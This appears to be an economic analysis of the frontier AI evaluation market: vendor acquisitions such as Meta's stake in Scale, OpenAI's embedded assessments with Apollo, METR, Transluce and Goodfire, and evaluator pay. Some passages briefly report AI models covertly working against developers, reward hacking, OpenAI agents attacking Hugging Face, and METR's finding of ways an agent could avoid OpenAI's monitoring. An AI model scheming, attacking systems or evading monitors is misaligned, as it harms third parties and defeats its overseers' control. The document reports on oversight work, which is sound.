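| 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −6 |
| 3 | −4 | −10 |

Losing a single rival is enough to cancel the gain from the tooling, even if that rival's team finds other work. These figures cover one round of assessments. A real purchase price would cover many years, but if every new model needs new tooling, the gain and the loss recur and the comparison stays the same.

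A can also get the tooling without buying the vendor, by paying 1.5 towards the cost in advance, as in the earlier example. The two parties again gain 2 together, and the rivals stay. Buying the vendor makes more sense when A can't describe what it wants beforehand, or needs enough testing to keep all four teams busy by itself.

A might pay more if it benefited from its rivals' losses. Each rival that falls back on in-house tests is 2 worse off, and if each such loss were worth more than about 1.3 to A, three of them would make up the shortfall of 4. Competition lawyers call cutting off rivals' supply foreclosure, and developers' purchases in neighbouring markets raise the possibility. In May 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks to pay at least $300 million for Stainless, which makes software development kits and supplied OpenAI. The deal would have deprived OpenAI of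 a supplier, though that need not have been the motive. There is no evidence that OpenAI had such a motive in approaching Goodfire either.

### Meta's investment in Scale AI

Scale AI grew large by organising people to write, label and grade the examples that developers use to train their models. It also sells model evaluations and red-teaming, though these were never most of its business.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly twice the earlier valuation of $13.8 billion reported in Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, moved to Meta with about ten employees. He is now Meta's chief AI officer and remains Scale's chairman, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). *Meta Befriends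 Scale AI*, an article published soon after the deal, suggests that Meta also gained closer access to Scale's supply of training data.

Meta also promised to keep buying from Scale. Simplify's *Scale AI*, a profile on a jobs site, cites a Forbes estimate that Meta's yearly purchase commitment, which runs through 2030, equals nearly half of Scale's sales.

The deal formally gave Meta almost none of the residual control rights in Grossman and Hart's theory. Meta's shares carry no votes, so they don't let it decide whether Scale works for Google or what Scale does with Google's data. But Meta receives 49% of any profit Scale distributes, employs Scale's chairman and is probably Scale's largest customer. A rival deciding whether to share secrets with Scale would worry about those ties as much as about votes.

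### Which customers cut back

Google is the clearest case. It had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. That was equal to about 23% of Scale's 2024 revenue. Reuters reported after the deal that Google was cutting ties.

OpenAI is a weaker example because it had started to leave Scale well before Meta invested. According to AllMind AI's *Scale AI not 'winding down' following Meta deal*, OpenAI confirmed that it had been ending its work with Scale over the previous 6 to 12 months. AllMind AI also lists xAI among the clients that paused their work after the deal.

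Scale disputed that it had lost its independence. Dennis Cinelli, then its finance chief, said the company was "not captive to Meta" and still did business with all its customers. But CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) found that Scale's website listed Meta as a customer and did not list OpenAI, Google or xAI. None of the three answered CNBC's questions. Companies leave clients off their websites for many reasons, so the omission is only weak evidence that all three had left.

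Customers most likely left because of the material Scale handles. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, notes that customers give a training-data supplier unreleased model outputs, safety data, evaluation rubrics (the criteria for grading a model's answers) and product plans. Customers didn't need proof that Scale had passed any of this to Meta, because even a small chance of a leak could outweigh the benefit of staying, especially when other firms offered similar work. Meta's rivals may also have disliked paying a supplier whose profits partly go to Meta.

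In July 2025, a month after the deal, Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and stopped working with about 500 contractors. Jason Droege, who had replaced Wang, told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI work too quickly. That expansion may have looked excessive because Scale had lost customers, but the layoffs alone can't show how much of the problem Meta caused.

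### Scale in 2026

Scale told Forbes that its revenue rose from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025. Scale AI's *Scale's next era* (2026) reports that its data business did best in the second half of the year, after the Meta deal, and became profitable.

Total revenue can hide the loss of rival developers as customers, though. If Meta bought nearly half of what Scale sold in 2025, everyone else bought a little over $500 million. That is less than they spent in 2024, unless Meta was already spending more than about $350 million that year. Scale also says its sales of AI applications to businesses and governments were growing fast, so sales to rival developers probably fell by more than the total suggests. This calculation is rough because Meta's commitment may not have covered all of 2025.

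Scale has been moving away from its original business. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Droege described a shift from labelling towards applications and services, with a focus on government. Francis deSouza came from Google Cloud to succeed him as chief executive in August 2026, and *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) interprets the appointment as a sign of the same shift. That May, the Pentagon's AI office had raised its spending limit with Scale fivefold, to $500 million.

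In early December 2026 Scale laid off dozens more people, this time from the team that refines models for leading AI labs. The company said it was still investing in that business. A few days earlier, Scale AI's *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026) quoted deSouza as planning to "deepen our work with the world's leading AI labs".

OpenAI and Google may still be among those laboratories. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, names both as companies that the team helps, which conflicts with the idea that they left for good in 2025. They may have kept some less sensitive work with Scale or come back later, or the article may repeat an old client list. Without the contracts, it is safer to say that they cut back than that they left.

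### From data labelling to evaluation

Scale's experience is a warning for anyone who wants to buy an evaluation vendor, but Scale was easier to replace than some evaluation vendors are. A developer unhappy with Scale could send the same kind of work to Surge AI or Mercor, two competing suppliers of training data. Clients of a vendor that tests for deception or biological risk might stay after a rival bought it, at least until they had found or trained another vendor.

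The damage could also be greater for an evaluation vendor than for a labelling firm, because regulators and the public are supposed to trust the vendor's opinion. A labelling firm's customers want good data, and nobody else needs to believe that the firm is neutral. Few developers would want a competitor to see a red-teamer's findings about their models either, and a developer that leaves an evaluation vendor can run tests in-house instead.

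Scale's evaluation work shows that secrecy matters in only part of the business. Its evaluation laboratory published more than 450 evaluations of over 50 models in 2025 and introduced 15 new benchmarks. Anyone with ordinary access can run a benchmark on a released model, so Google can't easily stop Scale from testing its products, but it can refuse to show Scale an unreleased model or one without safeguards. A vendor bought by a developer could probably keep publishing scores for released models while losing the private work that requires a rival's consent.

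OpenAI let Goodfire work inside the company even though Anthropic had invested in Goodfire, so a rival's stake doesn't always drive clients away. But Anthropic is one of many investors in Goodfire, whereas Meta owns almost half of Scale and employs its chairman. Two cases are too few to show how large a stake must be before it worries other clients.

### Purchases that went further

OpenAI's deal with Promptfoo is the best example of a frontier developer buying a testing company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed on 9 March 2026 to buy the startup for an undisclosed price. Promptfoo had raised about $23 million, and investors had valued it at $86 million in 2025. The deal had not closed when OpenAI announced it, and the public reports cover the agreement but not its completion.

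Promptfoo makes software that companies use to test the security of their AI applications. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, the software can simulate jailbreaks, leaks of sensitive data and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. OpenAI planned to build the software into Frontier, its platform for businesses that create and manage AI agents.

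Those customers mostly want to find their own mistakes, so they have less need of a neutral tester. Promptfoo's main tool is also open source, and The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to acquire Promptfoo* reported that the project would continue after the purchase. If OpenAI neglected it, others could continue developing the published code. That limits what OpenAI can do to rivals that use the tool, so they have less reason to worry about who owns it.

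In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that OpenAI had begun discussing a purchase of Trail of Bits, a security company that hunts for flaws in open-source code and repairs them. The size of the possible deal was unknown. The two companies already worked together on OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* project, where security researchers use OpenAI's models to help repair widely used software such as Python and cURL.

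OpenAI was trying to build a large cybersecurity business, so Trail of Bits would have brought it skills it could sell. This deal and the Promptfoo purchase are quite different from buying METR or Apollo Research for their opinion of a new model. No frontier developer appears to have bought a firm whose main product is independent assessments of frontier models.

The value of independence may explain this, but so may the kinds of organisation that do the work. METR is a nonprofit with no shareholders who could sell it, and the government institutes are not for sale. Irregular and Goodfire are easier to buy in principle, but investors have recently valued such firms at more than a billion dollars, which gives their owners a good reason to wait to sell.

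### When buying a tester makes sense

A developer that owns its testing team can show it everything without negotiating a confidentiality agreement, and can send it to investigate an incident the same night. It can also keep the team's knowledge of its systems from one model to the next, as long as the people stay. OpenAI would have found all this useful in the summer of 2026, when it was trying to explain the breaches.

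However skilled, the owned team would be an in-house team. Part of the 10 that an assessment is worth to A comes from its being done by an outsider. The tooling adds a net 2, so if independence accounts for more than 2 of the 10, the purchase loses value even if every rival stays. A would also still need another vendor for any test that the law or its customers require from a third party. If only one other suitable vendor remained, A would pay that vendor 4 or more, on top of what it had paid to buy the first.

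Most frontier developers therefore seem better off buying a testing firm's tooling than buying the firm. Buying the firm is easier to justify when its product is software for internal use, as Promptfoo's is, or when the firm has few other important clients to lose.

A purchase can also hurt developers that had no part in it. Suppose competition between two identical idle vendors keeps a rival's price for an assessment at 2. If A buys one of them and the rival no longer trusts it, the rival has only one vendor left, and its price rises to 4. In a related argument, Marie-Laure Allain, Claire Chambolle and Patrick Rey showed in 2016 that a company that buys its supplier to avoid hold-up can expose its competitors to hold-up, because they now have to rely on the remaining supplier or on one that belongs to a rival. Those competitors may then invest less, which in this market could mean spending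 less on preparing their models for outside tests.

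## OpenAI's embedded assessments: bargaining over access

After its talks to buy Goodfire reportedly ended, OpenAI let Goodfire's researchers work inside OpenAI instead. On 16 November 2026 it announced embedded assessments by Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. At least two of the four take no fee. They mainly want access to OpenAI's models, records and staff, and OpenAI decides how much they get. In return, some of them have secured the right to tell the public about the limits OpenAI sets. Apollo complained publicly about those limits less than three weeks after the announcement.

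### What the four organisations will do

The first assessments mostly cover models during training and internal use, before public release. Apollo Research had argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Outsiders can't study models at these earlier stages without access to the company's own systems.

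Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo is supposed to check: that training gave models no incentive to do this, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for what it does. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score). Goodfire will examine models' internals to help monitor and debug training.

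| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Staff | Six people | Unclear | People OpenAI has approved | Interpretability researchers |
| Initial access | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, some internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Model internals |
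| Payment | Unclear | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | No fee, but OpenAI pays for computing | Unclear |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
| Publication | Two reports | Unclear | One report, without results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
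| Disputes | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee | Unclear |

OpenAI's general protocols for embedded assessments cover disputes and publication, so METR and Goodfire probably have terms on both too. METR's agreement seems the least settled of the four. OpenAI says it intends to conduct two assessments with METR, but they have agreed only preliminarily on the second, a test of the system that monitors OpenAI's models.

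### Who gets paid, and in what

Transluce, a nonprofit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff accept payment for the pilot, and that OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks. METR's policy also rules out a fee.

It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, but a fee is possible because OpenAI has a standing offer to compensate assessors. A fee seems more likely for Goodfire, which is a company with investors and whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

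An evaluator that refuses money must get something else in return. In the running example, an assessment is worth 10 to developer A, its in-house tests are worth 4, and the vendor has another job worth 2. Suppose the vendor takes no fee, and each unit of access (another week with the model, say) is worth 1 to it. If each unit also lowers A's gain by 1, through staff time and the risk of leaks, access works exactly like money. The vendor needs at least 2 units, A will give at most 6, and Nash's rule sets the amount at 4 units, so each party gains 2.

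If a unit costs A 2 instead, A will give at most 3 units. Under Nash's rule they settle on 2.5 units, so A gains 1 and the vendor gains 0.5. If a unit costs A more than 3, they can't make a deal. In each of these cases, a paid vendor could take a fee of 4 and no extra access, and both parties would gain 2. Refusing money protects an evaluator from one kind of pressure, but it leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept.

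This assumes that the assessment is worth 10 to A however much access the vendor gets, but readers trust a report more if its authors saw more. If each unit of access also adds 1 to the assessment's value, a unit that costs A 2 has a net cost of 1, and the vendor gets 4 units again. An unpaid evaluator therefore does best when regulators, customers or journalists care how much it could see.

Transluce depends on OpenAI even though OpenAI can't threaten to withhold a fee. Donors may pay the nonprofit's staff, but they can't give it access to an unreleased model. Transluce also sees the pilot as a step towards a larger programme of placing its evaluators inside AI developers, which it can't run if the developers refuse.

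Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests in the pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing they need. An evaluator that finds something odd in the fifth week may want to run a large, unplanned experiment, and would then depend on OpenAI's goodwill to fund it.

An unpaid evaluator, however, can leave without losing income, while a commercial vendor that left halfway through a contract might have to lay off staff.

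### Who decides what the agreements leave open

Nobody could have listed in November everything an evaluator might want to see by January. The published terms deal with this mostly by setting out who decides what the evaluator can see.

| Open question | Who decides | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Should Transluce get more access? | OpenAI | Publish the request and OpenAI's answer |
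| Which employees may Apollo talk to freely? | OpenAI, by approving them in advance | Ask to talk to others |
| May Apollo publish what an employee said? | OpenAI, by formally confirming it | Establish the fact another way, or report that OpenAI declined to confirm it |
| What should METR look for in the data it gets? | METR | Set and change its own priorities |
| What should Transluce's report conclude? | Transluce | Write it, subject to redactions |

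OpenAI owns the models and the offices, so it keeps control of everything the agreements don't hand over. It decides who gets in and what material they see, and the evaluators decide how to study that material and what to conclude from it. This division is roughly what Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership predicts.

OpenAI chooses which models to release, so it also determines which of Transluce's results fall under the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce will study at least one such model. Risks during internal use were a main reason for letting evaluators in, yet Transluce can't publish its results on models used only internally.

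Transluce's redaction terms give OpenAI a lot of room to object, because nearly everything an evaluator learns inside OpenAI is non-public at the time. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind the finding. Readers might then see a serious conclusion without the evidence for it. Most unfavourable findings will probably rest on some confidential material, so OpenAI will rarely lack an acceptable reason to ask for a cut.

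Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only with employees on the approved list. NPR reported that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An employee who wants to raise a problem quietly may well decide not to after learning that the company will know about the conversation first.

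OpenAI had already said in September what it wanted from outside assessors. Constantin (2026) counts four areas and seven principles in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit. There is less reason to wait if the finding is that OpenAI's alignment tests are weak, and the delay gives the company time to prepare its reply.

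### What each side has sunk

Apollo is committing a lot of scarce labour to one developer, with six people working for four months, or two person-years. It also spent a couple of months before the pilot preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

Apollo gained some of its knowledge of OpenAI earlier, when the two organisations tested OpenAI's training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and studied how models behave when they know they are being tested. The methods should be useful at Anthropic or Google, but familiarity with OpenAI's training records and OpenAI's approval of particular staff are not useful there.

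Transluce risks less, since its pilot lasts only six weeks and it can take its own tools elsewhere afterwards. OpenAI's protocols also provide for cool-off periods. If these kept evaluators from working with a rival for some time after the pilot, they would weaken the evaluators' outside options.

OpenAI has had to prepare a secure workplace and assign engineers to explain its systems. It can reuse most of this for other evaluators, but not the public announcement, which named the four organisations and described their work. If Apollo withdrew now, OpenAI would probably look worse than if it had never invited Apollo.

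Suppose a public walk-out would cost developer A 2. Falling back on in-house tests is then worth 2 to A instead of 4, so the price rises from 4 to (10 − 2 + 2) / 2 = 5, whether the vendor takes it in money or in access that costs A the same amount. Now suppose the vendor has given up its other job to take part and can't get it back, so its outside option falls from 2 to 0. This alone would lower the price from 4 to 3. If both things happen, the price is 4 again, so each side can have a lot to lose from a breakdown without either gaining an advantage.

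According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight by arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that organisations like Apollo can do it. If Apollo said that it could not do these evaluations, that could embarrass OpenAI, and the company's argument would also be hard to sustain.

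### What the evaluators can do about a refusal

Transluce will report which access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions using a common standard, AEF-1. Apollo has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the pilot.

Such a right can make refusing access worse for A than granting it. Suppose the vendor asks to read the internal messages of A's safety staff, and granting this would reduce A's payoff by 1. If nobody outside will ever know about a refusal, A does best to refuse. If the vendor can publish the refusal, and readers would then trust the report so much less that its value to A falls by 1.5, A does better to agree.

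But if sharing the messages would lower A's payoff by 3, it will refuse anyway. The messages may contain trade secrets or show that A's managers ignored a warning. Readers can't tell which, so the right to publish works best against refusals made for convenience. Readers could put more pressure on developers by assuming the worst about every refusal, though this would also punish those with a legitimate reason.

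A list of refusals in a final report also comes too late to improve that report. During the pilot, Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's executives can't use redactions to hide a bad result from their overseers.

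How much this helps depends on the committee. Transluce describes it as independent, but it is part of the organisation under assessment, and the published terms don't require it to announce its decisions. If the committee sided with OpenAI's executives, Transluce could still say publicly that the restrictions had affected its conclusions.

The evaluators' reputations also give them some leverage. Mowshowitz criticises the terms but considers the four organisations good choices, and OpenAI benefits from their reputations only while they are willing to stand behind the work. If Apollo left in protest, OpenAI could ask METR or Transluce to take over its questions, since all three study misaligned behaviour. But either one might lack the staff, and it would have to explain why it had accepted terms that Apollo rejected.

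Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. As with General Motors and Fisher Body, the prospect of future dealings gives both sides a reason to behave well now. It may also make Transluce more cautious in its criticism, because OpenAI has three other evaluators, while Transluce has only a handful of developers to choose from. Transluce's promise to list every refusal helps here, because leaving out the list would obviously break the promise, whereas a vague report might pass for tact.

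METR's experience suggests that an evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access. In October 2026 METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring, after a three-week exercise by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. In November OpenAI announced that it still planned another test of its monitoring with METR. But the findings concerned faults that OpenAI could fix, and the company might be less welcoming to an evaluator who concluded that it should stop training a model.

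### Apollo's complaint

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company meant to give. He also said OpenAI was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going", as Faisal reported.

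The public description of the pilot doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI had said it would provide selected models and training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The plural "models" favours Apollo, but "selected" lets OpenAI choose which ones, and the description covers only the first of two stages. The full agreement may be more precise, or this may be one of the points it left open.

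If Apollo found a model attempting subversion in one part of one training run, that would be important evidence against OpenAI's safety claims. If it found nothing, it would have learned little about the claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, because checking that claim requires records from outside the training run. Nightingale wrote in a memo that Apollo's access was not enough to assess the claims it had been assigned, and was less than OpenAI had promised in its announcement.

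Each side could accuse the other of hold-up in Benjamin Klein's broad sense. OpenAI may be using Apollo's commitment of six people to the project to get a narrower assessment, while Apollo may be using OpenAI's public commitment to get a wider one. Chen's complaint fairly describes how the right to speak works as a bargaining tool, because Apollo spoke while OpenAI was still deciding, when speaking could affect the decision.

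Apollo also spoke early, when it had probably used little of its four months and could still have moved its staff to other work without losing much. By March it would have put in most of the effort, and carrying out a threat to leave would have meant giving up the reports it had worked for.

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo accepted the pilot even though it had said the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. This suggests that Apollo had little power to insist on better terms in November, or that it expected to improve them once inside. The talks were still going on in early December. Other evaluators will have reason to complain early too if OpenAI widens the access, but they may decide to keep quiet if it doesn't invite Apollo back.

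### The September pledge and the case for a small start

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Details of the Hugging Face attack had already come out, and Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the developers' commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on real decisions.

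The pilot falls short of the pledge. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, and did not mention what Altman had said in September. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. But he credits OpenAI with voluntarily bringing in credible evaluators to do valuable work.

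"Employee-like" access was a vague promise, since employees of a large company don't all see the same things. Some of the evaluators can open the training records of an unreleased model, which an engineer who works on billing probably can't. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The evaluators may therefore see more than an ordinary employee in some respects. But an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking first, and such conversations may be how an outsider would learn which records to request.

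There is a reasonable case for starting with a short pilot. OpenAI can widen access later, but it can't undo a leak of its training methods. It told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A pilot can show which records evaluators need and whether they handle them carefully. It also limits how much evaluators invest before they know whether OpenAI keeps its word. A cautious nonprofit might well choose six weeks over a year for a first attempt.

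Evaluators can't tell from a small start whether OpenAI intends to go further. OpenAI gets much of the good publicity when it announces the programme, while the evaluators get deeper access later, if at all. They would be safer if the first agreement set conditions for the next stage. For example, it could allow everyone who handled confidential material properly for six weeks to then talk to any willing employee. Transluce has an intended date for its follow-up, but the two sides haven't settled the details.

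The critics seem right that the pilot doesn't deliver what Altman promised, but it is too early to say that OpenAI has abandoned the promise. The follow-up with Transluce and the second stage of Apollo's work should make that much clearer, because by then OpenAI will have had time to see how the evaluators behave.

### Anthropic's pledge and its record

Anthropic pledged employee-level access first, and Altman made his pledge in response. Anthropic's record includes METR's exercise inside the company in March and METR's investigation of the incidents with Irregular.

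In November, METR also published an assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. So Anthropic, like OpenAI, has let an outside evaluator publish an uncomfortable finding.

These projects show that Anthropic grants serious access for particular questions, but not that it has given outsiders the general access of an employee. The first project also took place months before the pledge. Judged by METR's work alone, the two developers don't look very different. Each has let METR spend three weeks attacking its monitoring, for example. OpenAI's shortfall is easier to see partly because four organisations and their critics have described its terms in detail.

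Competition between the two developers probably helps the evaluators. As in the running example, a second developer helps a vendor most when the vendor can't serve both. METR has few people who can do this work, so it could in principle send them to whichever developer lets them see more, and ask the other to match that access. So far this competition has had a clearer effect on what developers promise than on what they provide. An evaluator can use one developer's terms to bargain with another only if it is free to disclose them, so the right to publish its working conditions is valuable well beyond a single pilot.

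## The supply of skilled evaluators

METR can choose between Anthropic and OpenAI partly because it has so few people to send. Outside testing as a whole depends on a small group of specialists, whom developers also want to hire. This scarcity benefits the specialists but may not benefit the testing firms that employ them, because much of the extra money from rising demand may go to staff pay instead of profit.

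### How many evaluators there are

There is no reliable public count of the people who tested frontier models for outside organisations in 2026. The best figures each cover a single organisation, and some are a year old.

| Organisation | People | Year |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 35 | 2026 |
| Irregular | 50 | 2026 |
| Apollo Research | 19 | 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 2025 |

METR's figure comes from 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. The 2025 figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an unofficial count of people working on AI safety.

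The four organisations have about 150 people, but some are managers or support staff. In November METR listed 25 technical staff on its website. If about 70% of the staff at all four are technical, they have roughly 110 evaluators and engineers. Including the smaller vendors and the American government's testers, the total is probably a few hundred, though this is a rough guess. Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI would have been almost a third of Apollo's 2025 staff.

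Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, thinks the main bottleneck is people. She told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needs and would ideally be many times larger. It had 31 people in 2025 and has added only about four since.

Time and access to the model also limit how much testing a vendor can do. Some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. Under these conditions, a vendor that doubled its staff could not double its testing.

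### Why tests wear out

Evaluators also have to keep replacing their tests. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In their model, a question's power to tell the best AI models apart is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, because a question is useless if every model gets it right or every model gets it wrong. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have optimised for it.

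As models improve, questions have to get harder to stay useful. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer people can write harder questions. They argue that ten thousand ordinary annotators can't replace a hundred experts.

METR says that models are close to the limit of what its test of task length can measure, and it is building a replacement. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

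### What the wage data cover

Esposito and Zhang also looked at the pay of more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance on micro1, a platform that hires professionals to help train and evaluate AI. On average, these professionals earned about 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% for those with the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks, and close to zero for routine work.

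After adjusting for the worker's field, credentials and experience, Esposito and Zhang found that the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The difference stayed large when they also adjusted for the time each task took.

These workers are experts in their own fields, not safety evaluators. A doctor who writes a difficult diagnostic question doesn't need to know how to catch a model hiding its abilities. The average premium may also exaggerate scarcity, because professionals have little reason to join the platform unless it pays more than their main job, and hourly work often lacks the benefits of a salaried job. The pay gap between hard and easy tasks is more convincing, since workers on both use the same platform.

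### Pay for safety evaluators

METR's job advertisements are more direct evidence about the market for safety evaluators. In 2026 METR offered researchers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and said it might pay exceptional people much more. METR (2026) also advertised for an engineer to run its cloud testing systems, at $285,548 to $428,581. The highest salary it advertised that summer was $503,000, according to 金融界.

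METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI laboratories. If they are, the main difference in pay is shares. The Next Web (2026) pointed out in June that Anthropic and OpenAI could offer recruits shares before going public. Anthropic went public in November, according to the Associated Press, so it can no longer do that, but it can still pay new recruits partly in shares.

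METR and government institutes can't offer employees shares, and public-sector pay rules usually limit the institutes' salaries. Irregular and Goodfire can offer shares, which might rise further than a developer's but are also more likely to end up worthless. Ranking these employers properly by pay would require comparable 2026 pay ranges from developers, for-profit vendors and government institutes. METR's figures show only that a donor-funded vendor has to pay several hundred thousand dollars a year to compete.

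### Moves between employers

Some people have left developers for METR anyway. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reported in September that Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind were moving into independent safety research. Engels is now on METR's technical staff.

Benton (2026) announced in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he too would join METR. He doubts there will be the political will to slow AI down while outsiders can't see what happens inside the companies. He wants to show that independent checks are possible, and he doesn't mention pay.

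Evaluators have also moved to other kinds of employer. Nick Cammarata went from OpenAI to Goodfire, a for-profit vendor. Michael Chen left METR and now advises California's emergency services office on frontier AI risk, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme.

These examples probably give a misleading picture of the overall flow, because people who leave a developer over safety concerns often explain why in public. People who leave a vendor for a better-paid job at a developer have less reason to do so.

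Developers' own staff could still be a large source of recruits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people can control it. If one in twenty of them joined a vendor, vendors would gain about 65 people, almost twice METR's staff. But signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and many of the signatories may not have the right skills.

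### Who gains from the shortage

The earlier price calculations left out the vendor's payroll. Suppose the vendor pays its team 1 whichever job the team does. Developer A still pays 4 for an assessment, which leaves the vendor with a margin of 3.

When only an outside test is credible, the price is 5.5, as before, and the vendor's margin rises to 4.5 if the team's pay stays the same. But if other employers could earn as much from the team, they might bid its pay up to 2.5. The vendor's margin then falls back to 3, and the whole price increase goes to the team.

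| Situation | Price A pays | Team's pay | Vendor's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Only an outside test is credible, pay unchanged | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Only an outside test is credible, rivals bid up pay | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| In-house tests still credible, A tries to hire the team and the vendor matches its offer | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The last row shows what can happen when a customer competes for the vendor's staff. A offers the team 3 to work in-house, and the vendor must match it. The price stays at 4 because the vendor owes the salaries even if the talks with A fail. If the vendor could let the team go when the talks failed, the price would rise to 4.5 and A would bear part of the cost of its own offer.

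A vendor can keep a profit margin only on things its staff can't take with them when they leave, such as its test suites, reputation or access agreements. Apollo Research has published reports under its own name for years, and a researcher who leaves can't immediately offer a developer the same credibility. A new firm of three highly skilled evaluators would have much less to protect its margin.

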